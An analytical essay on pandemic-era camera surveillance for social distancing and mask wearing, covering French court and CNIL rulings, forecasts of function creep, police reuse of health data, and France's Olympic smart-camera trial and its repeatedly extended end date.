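A month before CNIL's warning, the Conseil d'État stopped the Paris police from using drones to enforce the lockdown. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'homme had challenged the practice, and they appealed after a lower court rejected their case on 5 May 2020.

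The Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 18 mai 2020* (2020) describes a fairly small drone operation. Since 18 March, the police had flown drones every day, one at a time, and filmed for two to three hours a day on average. The pilot could send live pictures to a command centre, where an officer decided whether to send a unit to disperse a gathering. The drones also carried loudspeakers. The police said they were looking for gatherings and not trying to identify anyone.

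Their written instructions dated from 14 May, the day before the hearing. Pilots were to fly at 80 to 100 metres, film with a wide angle and leave the zoom off. The drones no longer carried memory cards, so they recorded nothing.

The judge accepted that the purpose was legitimate and that flights following these instructions would not seriously violate anybody's rights. But the drones had a zoom and could fly lower, and nothing in the equipment prevented the police from identifying people. The judge therefore classed the images as personal data and the live viewing as processing. French law required a decree or ministerial order for such processing by the state, issued after CNIL had given an opinion. No decree or order had been issued, so the judge found a serious and manifestly illegal violation of privacy and ordered the police to stop.

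The order allowed the flights to resume if the government issued the missing regulation or the police fitted the drones with technology that made it impossible to identify people, whatever the drones were used for. The police tried the second option, using software that automatically blurred people in the video before it reached the command centre, and went on using drones at demonstrations. La Quadrature du Net sued again and lost in the lower court, which considered only the blurred pictures that officers received.

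The Conseil d'État's *Decision n° 446155* (2020), issued on 22 December by two chambers sitting together, overturned that judgment. The court held that blurring was just one step in a process that began when the drone captured an image. A server then split the video into frames, found the ones that contained personal data, blurred them and reassembled the video. Because the original images could identify people, the court held that the whole operation counted as processing personal data, even if officers saw only the blurred video.

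The minister had also failed to show that the police needed drones to keep such gatherings safe. The court ordered the police to stop the flights until the government issued a regulation.

This reasoning fits distance monitoring closely. Like blurring software, a distance monitor has to find the people in each frame before it can measure the distances between them. It produces dots or a daily total rather than blurred figures, but both systems usually start from pictures in which somebody could be recognisable. The ruling was interim and concerned the police, so it did not bind a shop with a distance monitor. However, the GDPR defines personal data and processing in the same terms as the police directive.

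CNIL had meanwhile been investigating the use of drones elsewhere in France. According to CNIL (2021), its president wrote to the Interior Ministry on 23 April 2020, after press reports that police in Cergy-Pontoise and gendarmes in Haute-Garonne were using drones to enforce the lockdown. CNIL ended the investigation in January 2021 by formally reprimanding the ministry.

### Two kinds of thermal camera

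Lisses, a town south of Paris, installed a fixed thermal camera in a municipal building and gave its staff portable ones to use in schools. The Ligue des droits de l'homme asked the Conseil d'État to stop both. In the court's *Ordonnance du 26 juin 2020* (2020), case no. 441065, the judge allowed the fixed camera but banned the portable ones, treating only the portable ones as data processing.

The fixed camera showed people a colour if their temperature was above normal. They chose whether to stand in front of it and could enter the building either way. The camera had no memory, and no town employee operated it or saw the results. Since the town collected no data, the judge ruled that there was no processing under the GDPR.

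In the schools, municipal staff used cameras to take the temperatures of pupils, teachers and other employees on arrival and during the day. Adults with an abnormal reading had to leave, and parents had to collect children who had one. These cameras did not record anything either, but the town's staff obtained information from them and acted on it, which was enough for this to count as processing.

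The judge also ruled that comparing a temperature with a norm and displaying a colour to show the difference was automated processing, but that merely measuring the temperature was not. The data was personal because staff already knew whose temperature they were taking, whether or not the thermal image could identify anyone.

Health data has special protection, and the town met none of the conditions for using it. No law or decree authorised the cameras, and the people operating them were not health professionals. The town said families had consented, but it could not prove this for each child, and consent would not have been free because children had to accept the checks to attend school. The town had also not carried out an impact assessment, an analysis of the risks to people's rights, and this omission alone would have made the processing illegal.

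Many distance monitors would be classified the same way as the school cameras, even if they store no faces. Software that marks two people in red when they are less than a metre apart compares a measurement with a norm. A supervisor who receives the alert and speaks to the workers is acting on that information and probably knows their names.

A warning screen is closer to the fixed camera, especially one like Amsterdam's, which stored nothing and could not keep people out of a building. But other people could see the screen, so it would not clearly qualify for the exception. The case for Amazon's screens is weaker because a manager might also be watching. No French court appears to have ruled on either.

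Bioy (2020), in *Caméras thermiques et surveillance sanitaire, quel régime ?*, found the Lisses ruling more reasonable than the May decision on drones, which he thought relied heavily on what the police might do in future. But he questioned how well the fixed camera protected people's anonymity. If the entrance hall also had ordinary security cameras, somebody could identify the people being tested, watch their reactions or notice who avoided the test.

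He also pointed out that a check people can ignore may have no health benefit. This is a serious problem for a fever camera, because someone determined to enter can walk round it, but less so for a distance screen, which may help people who want to keep apart but misjudge the gap.

The court took into account that experts disputed the value of temperature checks. France's public health council had advised against them in April, and Bioy reports that the checks would detect fewer than 20% of contagious people. An operator of distance monitors would have struggled to make a better case, since there was no good evidence that the monitors prevented infections.

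### The mask decree of 2021

The government supplied the missing rules for mask cameras in a decree of 10 March 2021, which allowed public transport operators to use their existing security cameras to estimate how many passengers were wearing masks. CNIL had objected in June 2020 that passengers had no workable way to refuse, and the decree addressed this by removing their right to refuse.

CNIL's *Délibération n° 2020-136 du 17 décembre 2020* (2020), its opinion on the draft, accepted this solution. The GDPR allows a country to restrict the right to object for an important public interest such as health, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate and the legal text contains specific safeguards. CNIL based its approval on several limits:

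- Operators could use the system only while masks were compulsory on public transport, and for one year at most.
- The system could not identify passengers or use biometric data.
- Operators could not use it to prosecute people or to send enforcement officers to the spot. They could play standard announcements where too few people wore masks, and reassign staff who explained the rules.
- The software would analyse the video live, and the operator would delete the images almost immediately.

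CNIL asked for two additions to the decree. It should state openly that an algorithm would analyse the images, and it should require operators to tell passengers that they could not object. The second addition mattered all the more because passengers would also lose, in practice, their rights to see and correct their images, which would already have been deleted.

According to the Automobile Club, the final decree permitted two purposes: producing statistics on mask wearing and adapting public information. The official information site Service-Public.fr told passengers that the software measured only the number of people detected and the percentage wearing masks.

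La Quadrature du Net still considered the decree illegal. According to *The French Government Permits Automated Video Surveillance of Mask Wearing*, the group argued that French law lists 11 purposes for security cameras and that collecting statistics is not one of them. It also argued that people could count masks at selected points in the network. Privacy International's *France to use CCTV to monitor mask-wearing on public transport* adds the complaint that the government acted by decree and avoided a debate in parliament.

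The argument for counting by hand is strong. If nine passengers in ten wear masks, a random sample of 400 gives the rate to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. That is accurate enough to decide whether a line needs more posters, and one person could count that many passengers in a busy station fairly quickly. Cameras are better if an operator wants new figures for hundreds of places every 15 minutes, but the operator should then explain how it would use so many.

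CNIL did not require that proof in advance, but recommended that the authorities regularly assess how much the cameras contributed to the overall health strategy and send it the results. It also repeated its warning that even a temporary system could make people used to surveillance.

The decree covered only masks. A transport company that wanted to use the same cameras to measure the distance between passengers could not rely on the decree and would still have had to solve the problem of the right to object.

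### When is a total a statistic?

Under the French decisions, the figure that 90% of passengers in a large station wore masks is not personal data because it identifies nobody, but software that calculates it from pictures of recognisable passengers does process personal data. The same applies to a daily total of distancing breaches. CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024), a later summary of the law, applies this distinction to camera statistics in general.

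French rules are more lenient toward statistical work and can exclude the right to object if objections would make that work impossible or seriously hinder it. The difficulty is deciding which systems really produce statistics, since almost any surveillance camera can also produce a total.

In a draft position that RATP's *Observations relatives à la consultation publique de la CNIL* (2022) quotes, CNIL proposed that a system triggering an immediate response would usually not count as statistical. CNIL said there should be a delay between filming people and using the result, and any measure taken should affect a different group from the people counted. Its example was a shopping centre that chooses its weekend advertisements using visitor numbers from earlier weekends.

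RATP objected that a week's delay made no sense for a metro. It wanted to measure how full a train was as it left one station and show this to passengers waiting at the next. Those passengers would not be the people counted, and the information would be useless a week later. This is a good objection to a fixed delay, but not to the rule about different groups.

London's pavement widening would easily meet these criteria, because Transport for London could use weeks of measurements to change a street for later pedestrians. Using a loudspeaker to tell two people to move apart would fail both criteria, even with an identical camera and detector, because the response is immediate and directed at the people just measured.

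### Outside France

The GDPR's definitions applied across the EU, including Belgium and Germany, and Britain kept them in its own law after leaving. National courts and regulators could still apply them differently. Under the reasoning of the French drone ruling, VivaCity would still be processing personal data if people could be identified in its original video, even though it discarded that video. The German labour court in Wesel had reasoned similarly when it ruled that anonymisation did not allow Amazon to bypass its works council.

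People in the United States had much less legal protection. The country has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, and filming people in a public street is usually legal. Some states, most notably Illinois, restrict the collection of biometric data such as face and fingerprint scans, but a distance monitor does not need these. Most American workers also have no elected council that can veto a monitoring system. Opponents of Westport's police drone stopped it by protesting rather than by winning a court case.

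## Why did people expect the monitoring to stay, or to end?

Much of the opposition to pandemic surveillance in 2020 concerned what would happen afterwards. Albert Gidari, a Stanford privacy expert, thought the technology might stay and its purpose change. He feared that shops would reuse their distancing video to catch shoplifters. Stanford CIS quotes him making the same point about employers, calling "mission creep" the biggest risk even where a system had started as a health measure, because vendors could adapt it to monitor other behaviour.

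People who expected the monitoring to end usually meant only the distance measurements. Both sides could be right, since a shop could stop measuring distances within months but keep analysing its video for other reasons.

### The forecasts of spring 2020

In *The world after coronavirus* (20 March 2020), the historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted that many short-term emergency measures would become a lasting part of life. He argued that governments in an emergency make decisions within hours that would normally take years, and use immature technology because doing nothing seems riskier. Even with no infections left, he argued, a government could always point to another danger, such as a second wave or a new strain of Ebola, and say it still needed its surveillance.

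Harari's example of emergency measures outlasting an emergency was Israel, which declared a state of emergency during its 1948 war and never ended it. The government used it to justify press censorship, land confiscation and special rules for making pudding, and the pudding rules stayed in force until 2011. In 2020, Harari mainly feared devices that track body temperature and heart rate, because governments could use them to work out what people feel. Cameras that measure distance collect less intimate data, but his argument about emergencies applies to them too.

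Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who exposed American mass surveillance in 2013, spoke by video link to a Copenhagen film festival on 23 March. He said emergency measures "tend to be sticky" because the authorities grow comfortable with a new power and start to like it, according to The Next Web's *Snowden warns* (2020). Business Doc Europe's *CPH:DOX. What Ed said* (2020) reports that he expected vaccines or herd immunity to end the pandemic within two years but thought the loss of rights would be permanent. The Washington Examiner's *Snowden warns of extended government surveillance after coronavirus pandemic* reports that he also asked when anyone could last remember "a brief suspension of civil liberties".

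In *Privacy vs. Surveillance in the Age of COVID-19* (2020), the security expert Bruce Schneier worried that haste and fear would keep people from making sure that surveillance measures ended and that nobody reused the data.

More than 100 organisations signed Amnesty International's *Joint civil society statement* (2020) of 2 April. They accepted that technology should help against the virus, but told governments not to increase digital surveillance unless they met eight conditions. Signing did not mean rejecting all monitoring, since one signatory, the Open Data Institute, later published the case study of London's Project Odysseus. The statement made demands, not forecasts, but Amnesty did expect surveillance powers to last. It said that governments had recently been reluctant to give up temporary ones, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Civil society groups call for protection of human rights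 in digital surveillance*.

Comer, Donelle and colleagues (2024), in *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, reviewed 226 publications from the first year of the pandemic and found 30 that warned of function creep or mission creep. They describe these discussions as largely speculative. The warnings mostly cited earlier emergencies after which surveillance had lasted, especially the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2020 the writers had little other evidence. Showing how often such measures last would also require a count of the ones governments dropped.

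### Five ways it could last

The general forecast that emergency measures would stay is almost impossible to refute, because some measure will always have survived somewhere. Separating the reasons people gave for the forecast makes it easier to test.

One reason to expect the monitoring to stay was that the equipment was already there. CNIL noted in its report on the pandemic that smart cameras relied largely on systems older than the crisis, sometimes with only a layer of software added. This made reuse cheap, but it also means that a camera still in a station years later isn't evidence that the monitoring continued, because the camera would have been there anyway. The software often came with a recurring fee, which gave owners a reason to cancel. At Actuate's price of $10 a month per camera, a firm with 50 cameras would save $6,000 a year by cancelling. An owner who bought equipment for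 distancing and found another use for it when the rule ended would be good evidence that reuse kept monitoring in place. Amazon's screens with depth sensors would therefore be a better test than an old security camera.

Vendors also had a financial reason to look for new uses. Surber (2020), in *Corona pan(dem)ic*, expected surveillance to persist partly because it could be profitable. SecurityInfoWatch's *Are Covid-19 measures blurring the lines between safety and employee monitoring?* describes large companies that saw a chance to make employee monitoring a standard tool. Its example is AWS Panorama, an Amazon device that adds image analysis to cameras built without it. Vendors could promote such a device for distancing at first and for other purposes later.

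An advertisement for a new use shows only what a vendor hopes to sell. It would be stronger evidence if customers bought software for distancing and then switched on another function. But some of these customers might only be resuming an earlier use, since Reuters reported that buyers had already used similar tools to profile shoppers and find construction workers without helmets. To find the effect of the pandemic, a researcher would have to compare these customers with similar firms that never monitored distancing.

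The third mechanism is legal precedent. The Tony Blair Institute's paper *A Price Worth Paying* (2020) gives an example from South Korea. After an outbreak of MERS, the country changed its law so that the health minister could collect private data from confirmed and potential patients without a warrant. The minister still had those powers when COVID-19 arrived. A government can therefore stop using a power when an epidemic ends and still have it for the next one.

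A later law allowing image analysis for another purpose would be evidence that the pandemic camera rules set a precedent, if there were also signs that lawmakers built on those rules. The law alone would not be enough, since governments were interested in smart cameras before 2020. Precedents can also restrict surveillance, as the French rulings against police drones did.

Agencies might also refuse to give up data. The evidence would be records kept past their deletion date, or police requests for data collected for health reasons. This is a serious worry for searchable video but a minor one for systems that keep only hourly totals. Whether monitoring ends also depends heavily on how the operator defines its purpose. The mask-counting trials in Paris and Cannes were meant to help the authorities anticipate future outbreaks, according to Privacy International's *France tests AI tools to detect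 mask compliance*. That purpose has no end point, because another outbreak is always possible. Surber likewise thought that fear of the next crisis could keep surveillance in place.

The last mechanism is habit. In its warning of 17 June, CNIL feared that smart cameras would get people used to being watched and called the cameras a risk to democracy, according to The Star's *French watchdog warns against Covid-19 smart surveillance* (2020). CNIL later raised a similar objection to cameras that estimate customers' ages in tobacco shops, according to ActuIA's *The CNIL opposes the use of smart cameras to estimate customers' age*.

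Habituation is the hardest of the five to demonstrate. A researcher would need to ask the same people about the same kind of camera before, during and after the pandemic, and compare places that had the monitoring with places that didn't. A lack of protest would be weak evidence of habituation, because people may instead have given up objecting or never have known that the cameras were analysing them.

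### How good is the comparison with 2001?

Snowden linked the loss of rights in a moment of panic to the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks. He also referred to the Patriot Act in an April interview (Aaro, 2020, *Edward Snowden warns that governments may use coronavirus to limit freedoms*). The US Congress passed that law, which greatly widened the government's surveillance powers, less than seven weeks after the attacks.

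The law is an especially useful precedent because 16 of its surveillance provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It gave the other two new expiry dates and kept extending them until they lapsed on 15 March 2020, eight days before Snowden spoke in Copenhagen. Most of the emergency powers therefore became permanent despite their expiry dates, but Congress had to keep voting on the remaining two, which ended after more than 18 years.

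The Tony Blair Institute argued that the pandemic differed from the usual security debate, in which people ask whether to sacrifice freedom and privacy to defend a way of life based on those values. "Covid-19 is not an ideology," it wrote, so changing the balance between citizens and the state would not be a capitulation. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of giving in to an enemy, but it doesn't address Snowden's point about whether officials give up a power once they have it.

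There are better reasons to doubt the comparison with surveillance after 2001. It is easier to tell when an epidemic has subsided than when a terrorist threat has, because governments can count infections and hospital admissions but not the attacks that might still happen. Phone records are also useful in almost any criminal investigation, while a record of how many pairs of people stood within two metres of each other loses most of its value when the two-metre rule ends. And much of the surveillance after 2001 was secret, which made it hard to oppose. Some distancing monitors were easy to notice, such as warning screens in warehouses, though pedestrians in Oxford could not have known that a traffic sensor was measuring the gaps between them.

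In one respect, distance monitoring was harder to end than the Patriot Act. Many employers and shops installed it without a new law, so no legislature would have to vote on renewing it.

The comparison therefore works less well for a shop that pays a monthly fee for distancing software than for state surveillance, where it works best. In Israel, for example, the government issued an emergency decree letting its security agency track coronavirus patients with technology normally reserved for fighting terrorism, after a parliamentary subcommittee had refused to approve the tracking.

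The memory of 2001 may also have made a repeat less likely. The Oxford philosopher Véliz wrote in *Privacy During the Pandemic and Beyond* that commentators had learned from 2001 to warn about temporary measures becoming entrenched. Such warnings can prevent that outcome if enough people act on them.

### Reasons to expect an end

The simplest reason to expect the monitoring to end was commercial. In April 2020, consultants to retailers and office landlords told Reuters that they had cautioned clients against buying tools they might need for only a few months. Shops have no interest in keeping customers two metres apart when nobody requires it, and factories lose time when maintenance workers have to take turns at a machine.

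History also gave people some reason to expect the monitoring to end. San Francisco made masks compulsory during the 1918 influenza pandemic and dropped the rule early in 1919. But rules like this are a daily nuisance to almost everybody, so there is constant pressure to end them. Surveillance that people don't notice creates no such pressure, and in South Korea legal powers remained after the MERS restrictions ended. History is therefore a good reason to expect distancing rules to end, but a weaker reason to expect the cameras to be removed.

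Véliz was cautiously optimistic for other reasons. Governments needed people to install contact-tracing apps, which gave the public some power to insist on better privacy. She also expected people to find it easier to avoid particular technologies once they could leave home again. Neither argument applies well to cameras, because they work without anyone's cooperation and people pass more of them when they return to offices, shops and stations than they did during a lockdown.

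### The case for giving up some privacy

Others accepted that the monitoring was intrusive but argued that it was justified for a time. The Tony Blair Institute's paper of 24 April 2020 described three possible outcomes: overwhelmed hospitals, an economy ruined by lockdowns, or far more digital surveillance. It admitted that liberal democracies would normally rule out surveillance on this scale, but considered the other two outcomes worse. It also conceded that nobody could know in advance exactly how well the technology would work.

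Harari called the choice between privacy and health a false one. He pointed out that South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had made some use of tracking apps but relied far more on testing, honest reporting and a well-informed public. The Tony Blair Institute cited South Korea and Taiwan as examples of what intrusive tracking could achieve. These countries did several things at once, so no one could tell from their early success how much the tracking had contributed.

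Parker, an ethicist at Oxford, and Fraser, of the university's Big Data Institute, argued with colleagues in *Ethics of instantaneous contact tracing using mobile phone apps* (2020) that an emergency does not justify every intrusion. At the time, the world had recorded almost 122,000 deaths and about a third of its people were under lockdown. They argued that a lockdown is itself a severe restriction, and that it applies to everybody, including people who pose no risk. In their view, governments could defend it only because they didn't know who was likely to be infected.

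An app that immediately warned the contacts of an infected person, combined with testing, could supply some of that knowledge. Many people could then return to normal life, and only those at risk of spreading the virus would need to stay home. Parker and colleagues concluded that using such an app was obligatory where feasible. They asked whether it could be right to keep a whole society locked down solely to protect privacy.

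They imagined a scale from Person A, who would not give up any privacy for any purpose, to Person Z, who would give up all of it for any reason. They expected few people to share A's view in a pandemic, and found Z's view ethically problematic as well. They thought a loss of privacy could be justified if it came with safeguards and was either necessary or significantly more effective than the alternatives.

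Parker and colleagues preferred a voluntary tracing app, with incentives if too few people installed it. Basu (2020), in *Effective Contact Tracing for COVID-19 Using Mobile Phones*, went further and defended India's decision to make its app compulsory in some situations.

These arguments concern phone apps and apply poorly to distance cameras. A camera cannot tell who is likely to be infected, so it cannot release anyone from a lockdown as Parker and colleagues hoped an app would. In most places the alternative to the camera was a guard, a head count or a wider pavement. The argument is stronger for a building site that the authorities would otherwise close, as Pepper Construction in Chicago feared. Even there, it holds only if the site could not stay open without the camera.

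At least one health official, Ted Long in New York, saw promise in the cameras. But Surber pointed out that a measure that doesn't work cannot be necessary, and there was hardly any evidence that distance monitoring prevented infections. Few operators of distance monitors could have passed a similar test for AI in public health set out in *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* (2026), which says an agency should first identify the threat, the decision it has to make, and the evidence that AI improves on conventional methods.

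### Expiry dates and other conditions

The defenders of temporary surveillance and its critics proposed many of the same safeguards:

| | Joint statement | Tony Blair Institute | Parker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Only as long as the current pandemic requires | Every measure lapses unless actively renewed | A convincing account of how long it will last |
| Purpose | Only the response to COVID-19, with no commercial use | Companies share data expressly for the response | Openness about proposed and actual uses |
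| Deletion | Time limits on keeping data | After 14 days to six months, depending on the data | Worth considering, but deletion has a cost |
| Review | Independent bodies, and remedies for people under surveillance | Independent oversight from the start | An oversight body, perhaps with members of the public |

A law with an expiry date, or sunset clause, ends unless its supporters gather enough votes to keep it, so its opponents don't have to gather enough votes to repeal it. *Solutions to Big Data Privacy and Security Challenges* proposes that the WHO urge governments to adopt such clauses for emergency surveillance.

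The joint statement's limit, "as long as necessary to address the current pandemic", depends on somebody deciding that the pandemic is over, and Israel's state of emergency shows that emergency measures can continue when nobody does. A fixed end date avoids this problem, though it may arrive in the middle of a new wave. The French mask decree combined the two approaches by tying the cameras to the mask rule and limiting them to one year.

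Deletion is more contentious. Parker and colleagues accepted that a legally enforceable promise to delete the data might persuade more people to use an app. They also argued that the pandemic had shown how poorly prepared the world was, and that the same data could help researchers protect future generations. If anybody kept it, they wanted clear rules on security, oversight and ownership. Because research is a respectable reason for keeping data, it could also become an excuse. The conflict is smaller for distance cameras, since researchers could learn a good deal from anonymous positions or totals without keeping any video.

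The main objection to expiry dates is that they end laws and erase data but leave the equipment in place. Big Think, discussing Snowden's warning, says the measures could gradually become normal if nobody enforces the sunset clauses, or could sit unused until a government willing to use them in new ways comes to power.

Suppose a law allows a station to measure distances between people until 31 December and requires it to delete the images by then. On 1 January, the station no longer has the legal permission or the data, but it still has the cameras, the computers that analyse their pictures and the staff who know how to run them. A software update could put the equipment to another use.

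Besides covering the data, an expiry clause could require the station to remove any equipment it had bought for distancing and end its contract with the vendor. But removing cameras that had been there for years would make little sense. For those, a permanent rule requiring fresh approval for every new kind of analysis would be more useful than an expiry date, because it would still apply after the emergency. A private employer who had installed the software without any special law would need a similar rule, perhaps in an agreement with the workforce. Under any of these rules, people would still be used to being analysed, though a public announcement that the cameras had stopped might remind them that such measures can end.

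## What remained of it by the end of 2026?

England dropped its distancing rule in July 2021, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention dropped its six-foot advice in August 2022. After that, hardly anyone had a use for a count of people standing too close together. Consultants had correctly warned shops and landlords against buying a tool that would be useful only briefly.

Most of those who warned in 2020 that surveillance would stay expected companies to find new uses for the software, police to want the data, governments to make emergency rules permanent, and the public to stop minding. Police did use pandemic data, but it came from phones rather than distance cameras. France legalised the automatic analysis of camera images, though mainly because of the Olympic Games.

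### What happened to the products?

Most vendors had added distance monitoring to products they already sold, so they could drop it without losing much. LandingAI kept selling software that inspects manufactured goods, and later added software that extracts information from documents. Voxel51, which had scored famous public places for crowding, turned to tools for managing the images that developers use to train AI. Smartvid.io, whose software monitored the building site in Deerfield, renamed itself Newmetrix, and Oracle bought it in 2022 for its ability to predict accidents on building sites. VivaCity's sensors could go back to counting traffic, which councils had bought them to do.

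None of this is strong evidence of function creep, because these firms returned to their earlier work or moved into a different business. A traffic sensor that counts bicycles in 2026 would probably be counting them even if the pandemic had never happened.

Apple bought Datakalab, which had counted masks in Cannes and Paris. Biometric Update's *Apple acquires French computer vision, facial analysis startup* (2024) reports that Apple completed the purchase in December 2023 and took on several employees, but not the founders. Datakalab specialised in shrinking neural networks to run on portable devices. Its software for public spaces turned images into statistics on the spot, in less than a tenth of a second. The company had also made software that judged cinema audiences' emotions from their faces.

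Biometric Update connected Apple's purchase of Datakalab with the AI features Apple was preparing for the iPhone. Apple has no obvious use for mask counts, but it can use neural networks that fit on a phone. If that connection is right, the part of the mask trial that survived was on-device processing, which Datakalab had presented as its protection for passengers.

Amazon's warning screens, which it built for distancing, would be a better test. According to MHD Supply Chain, by February 2021 Amazon was calling them a success in the United States, India and Europe and was still adding sites. Amazon does not appear to have announced when it switched them off or what it did with the cameras and depth sensors.

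Its decision would not have ended every installation anyway, because Amazon had published the code, called *distance-assistant*. Users who followed the installation guide created an account with the password "changeme", and anyone who did not change it was running a camera from a computer whose password was public.

### Police and the data from phones

An Associated Press investigation from December 2022, carried by MPR News (2022) and other outlets, provides the best evidence that pandemic surveillance was put to new uses. AP journalists spent more than a year interviewing sources and reading thousands of documents to trace what happened to technologies sold to "flatten the curve".

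The Israeli security agency Shin Bet had tracked coronavirus patients through their phones. In 2021 it used the same technology to send threatening messages to Arab citizens and residents whom it suspected of clashing with police. Some recipients only lived or worked nearby, or had been passing by, according to the investigation as published in The Independent. In one text, the agency told recipients that they had been "spotted" taking part in violence at the Al-Aqsa Mosque and would be held accountable.

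In Australia, police investigating the murder of a biker gang leader at a Perth speedway obtained check-in records for 2,439 fans who had attended a drag race there in December 2020. The fans had scanned a QR code at the entrance so health officials could contact them after an outbreak. The records contained names, phone numbers and arrival times, according to an Associated Press passage reproduced by the Tenth Amendment Center, an American group opposed to federal power. Western Australia's parliament passed a law in 2021 to stop police from accessing such records.

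Singapore's government had promised to use data from TraceTogether, the national contact-tracing app, only for tracing contacts. In January 2021 it told parliament that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. Police had already done so in a murder case. A law passed the next month limited police use of the data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime.

China's health codes gave officials more direct control. People in most cities needed a phone app to move about freely, and a red code could keep them out of trains and public buildings. In June 2022, bank customers who travelled to Zhengzhou to protest about their frozen deposits found that their codes had turned red, although they had no reason to think they were infected. The city later punished five officials.

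John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, told the Associated Press that state monitoring works like a ratchet and is very unlikely to go away once a government has it. The ratchet comparison fits Israel and China, where officials soon found other uses for a system they already had. But his claim that monitoring is very unlikely to go away is too strong, since Western Australia and Singapore restricted police access within months of the public learning about it, and China switched off its national travel-tracking app in December 2022.

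All four cases involved phone apps or phone records, not cameras measuring distances. Check-in records include a name and phone number. Nobody could have sent a threatening text using only a daily total of distancing breaches or a distance monitor's map, which shows people as dots. Searchable video of named employees at work would be more useful to an investigator, but police could already ask for ordinary security footage before 2020.

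### France writes a law for smart cameras

France's mask decree expired after its one-year term, though its critics had doubted that emergency measures would end. A few months later, in July 2022, CNIL set out its position on smart cameras in general.

CNIL concluded that police could not use software to detect suspicious or criminal behaviour in public unless parliament passed a specific law. It considered automatic analysis a change in both the degree and the nature of surveillance. It also argued that the country as a whole should decide whether such systems were necessary, instead of leaving the question to separate initiatives by individual towns. The Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025) quotes this position at length.

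Parliament passed such a law within a year. Article 10 of the Olympic Games law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse live images from security cameras and drones, as a trial, to protect large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The trial could run until 31 March 2025. CNIL lists the eight things the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
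- people or vehicles in a forbidden area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a sudden crowd movement
- too many people in one place
- a fire breaking out

The law banned face recognition and all other biometric identification. Trained staff had to check each alert before anyone acted on it.

Crowd density is the closest of the eight to distance monitoring, and the police used the software to check it at the first live test, a Depeche Mode concert in Paris on 5 March 2024, though not to prevent infection. Operators often set the alarm for groups of more than ten people with over five per square metre, or less than 0.2 square metres each. People packed as tightly as France's one-metre rule permitted would have had almost 0.9 square metres each, so a crowd could break that rule without setting off the alarm.

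In other ways the Olympic law went further than the mask decree, which had ruled out sending enforcement officers and keeping images. The Olympic cameras were meant to help staff decide whether to send someone. The software's developers and operators could also keep images used to design it and recordings of alerts for up to a year.

The court rulings of 2020 probably helped produce this outcome, because a government can answer the objection that no law authorizes a camera by passing such a law. The objection forced a public debate and brought limits, such as the ban on face recognition, but it could not block the cameras permanently.

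### What the Olympic cameras detected

The law required an independent evaluation, which few operators of distance monitors ever had. Four organisations took part in the trial: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes. The committee found that the results varied greatly with the task and camera position.

RATP's figures for the Olympic Games show how much depends on what counts as success:

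| What the software reported | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that mattered to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Dense crowd | 305 | 41 | 1 |

The crowd detector did well by the usual technical measure, with a precision of 88%, but only one of its 346 alerts gave staff information they needed. Across all three tasks, 14 of 2,085 alerts did so, or about one in 150. An alert can be correct but useless, for example if it reports a maintenance worker who is supposed to be on the track.

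The Paris police had better results during the Paralympic Games. Their software produced 431 alerts, nearly all for dense crowds, and the command room acted on 55 of them. But the organisations chose their own criteria, so the committee warned against overinterpreting the figures.

Nobody can calculate how many events the software missed, because people would have had to watch the same video and note each one. The committee asked for checks on samples, but only some operators did them, and only occasionally. SNCF did look into crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, but none of the cameras it had set up to detect dense crowds had been positioned to capture it.

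Some of the errors were similar to those of distance monitors. A person standing on a platform could appear to be on the track because their head and torso covered part of it in the image, the same mistake as measuring someone's position from their waist instead of their feet. The software had trouble separating people in a tight crowd when cameras were mounted high up, while cameras placed too close did not show whole bodies. Operators had calibrated the system in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Games forced them to turn some cameras off. Most seriously, the software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, for abandoned objects.

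The software had its worst start in Cannes, where it raised 37,194 alarms during the film festival in May 2024. Police managed to deal with 25,639 of them, none of which required sending anyone to the scene. Later tests in the town went better, after the supplier and the police had chosen lower cameras and raised the threshold for an alert. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software more likely to miss a real event.

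The committee concluded that the system had some operational value, but that the software alone had prompted very few interventions. Parliament had justified the trial by the exceptional risks of the Olympics, but the cameras were less useful there than at ordinary matches and concerts, because so many police officers were already present.

### The end date moves

The law of 2023 had a sunset clause, the safeguard that critics and defenders of pandemic surveillance had both recommended. Here is what became of it:

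| Date | What happened | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | The Olympic law creates the trial | 31 March 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | The Constitutional Council strikes down an extension | None, as the trial has already ended |
| 20 March 2026 | A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics revives the trial | 31 December 2027 |
| August 2026 | The RIPOST law on everyday security takes effect after review by the Constitutional Council | 2030 |

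In April 2025, the Constitutional Council struck down the extension, which members of parliament had attached to a bill on transport security. It ruled that the extension had no connection, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a submission on another case. The Council did not object to the cameras themselves. For almost a year, no law permitted this use of the software. The clause did force supporters of the cameras to win a new vote, and they won two within months.

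The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the evaluation's results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw reasons to extend the trial. In the lower house, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues argued in *Amendement N°CL318* that the evaluations had revealed a fairly glaring lack of effectiveness. A committee adopted their amendment, deleting the extension to 2030. The government proposed restoring it, with an end date of 31 December, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, and the final law includes the extension.

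"Glaring" is too harsh for the crowd detector but about right for the software that looked for fires and fallen people. The Sénat's reasoning is still worrying, because if weak results are a reason to keep testing, a trial can continue because it has failed to show that the software works.

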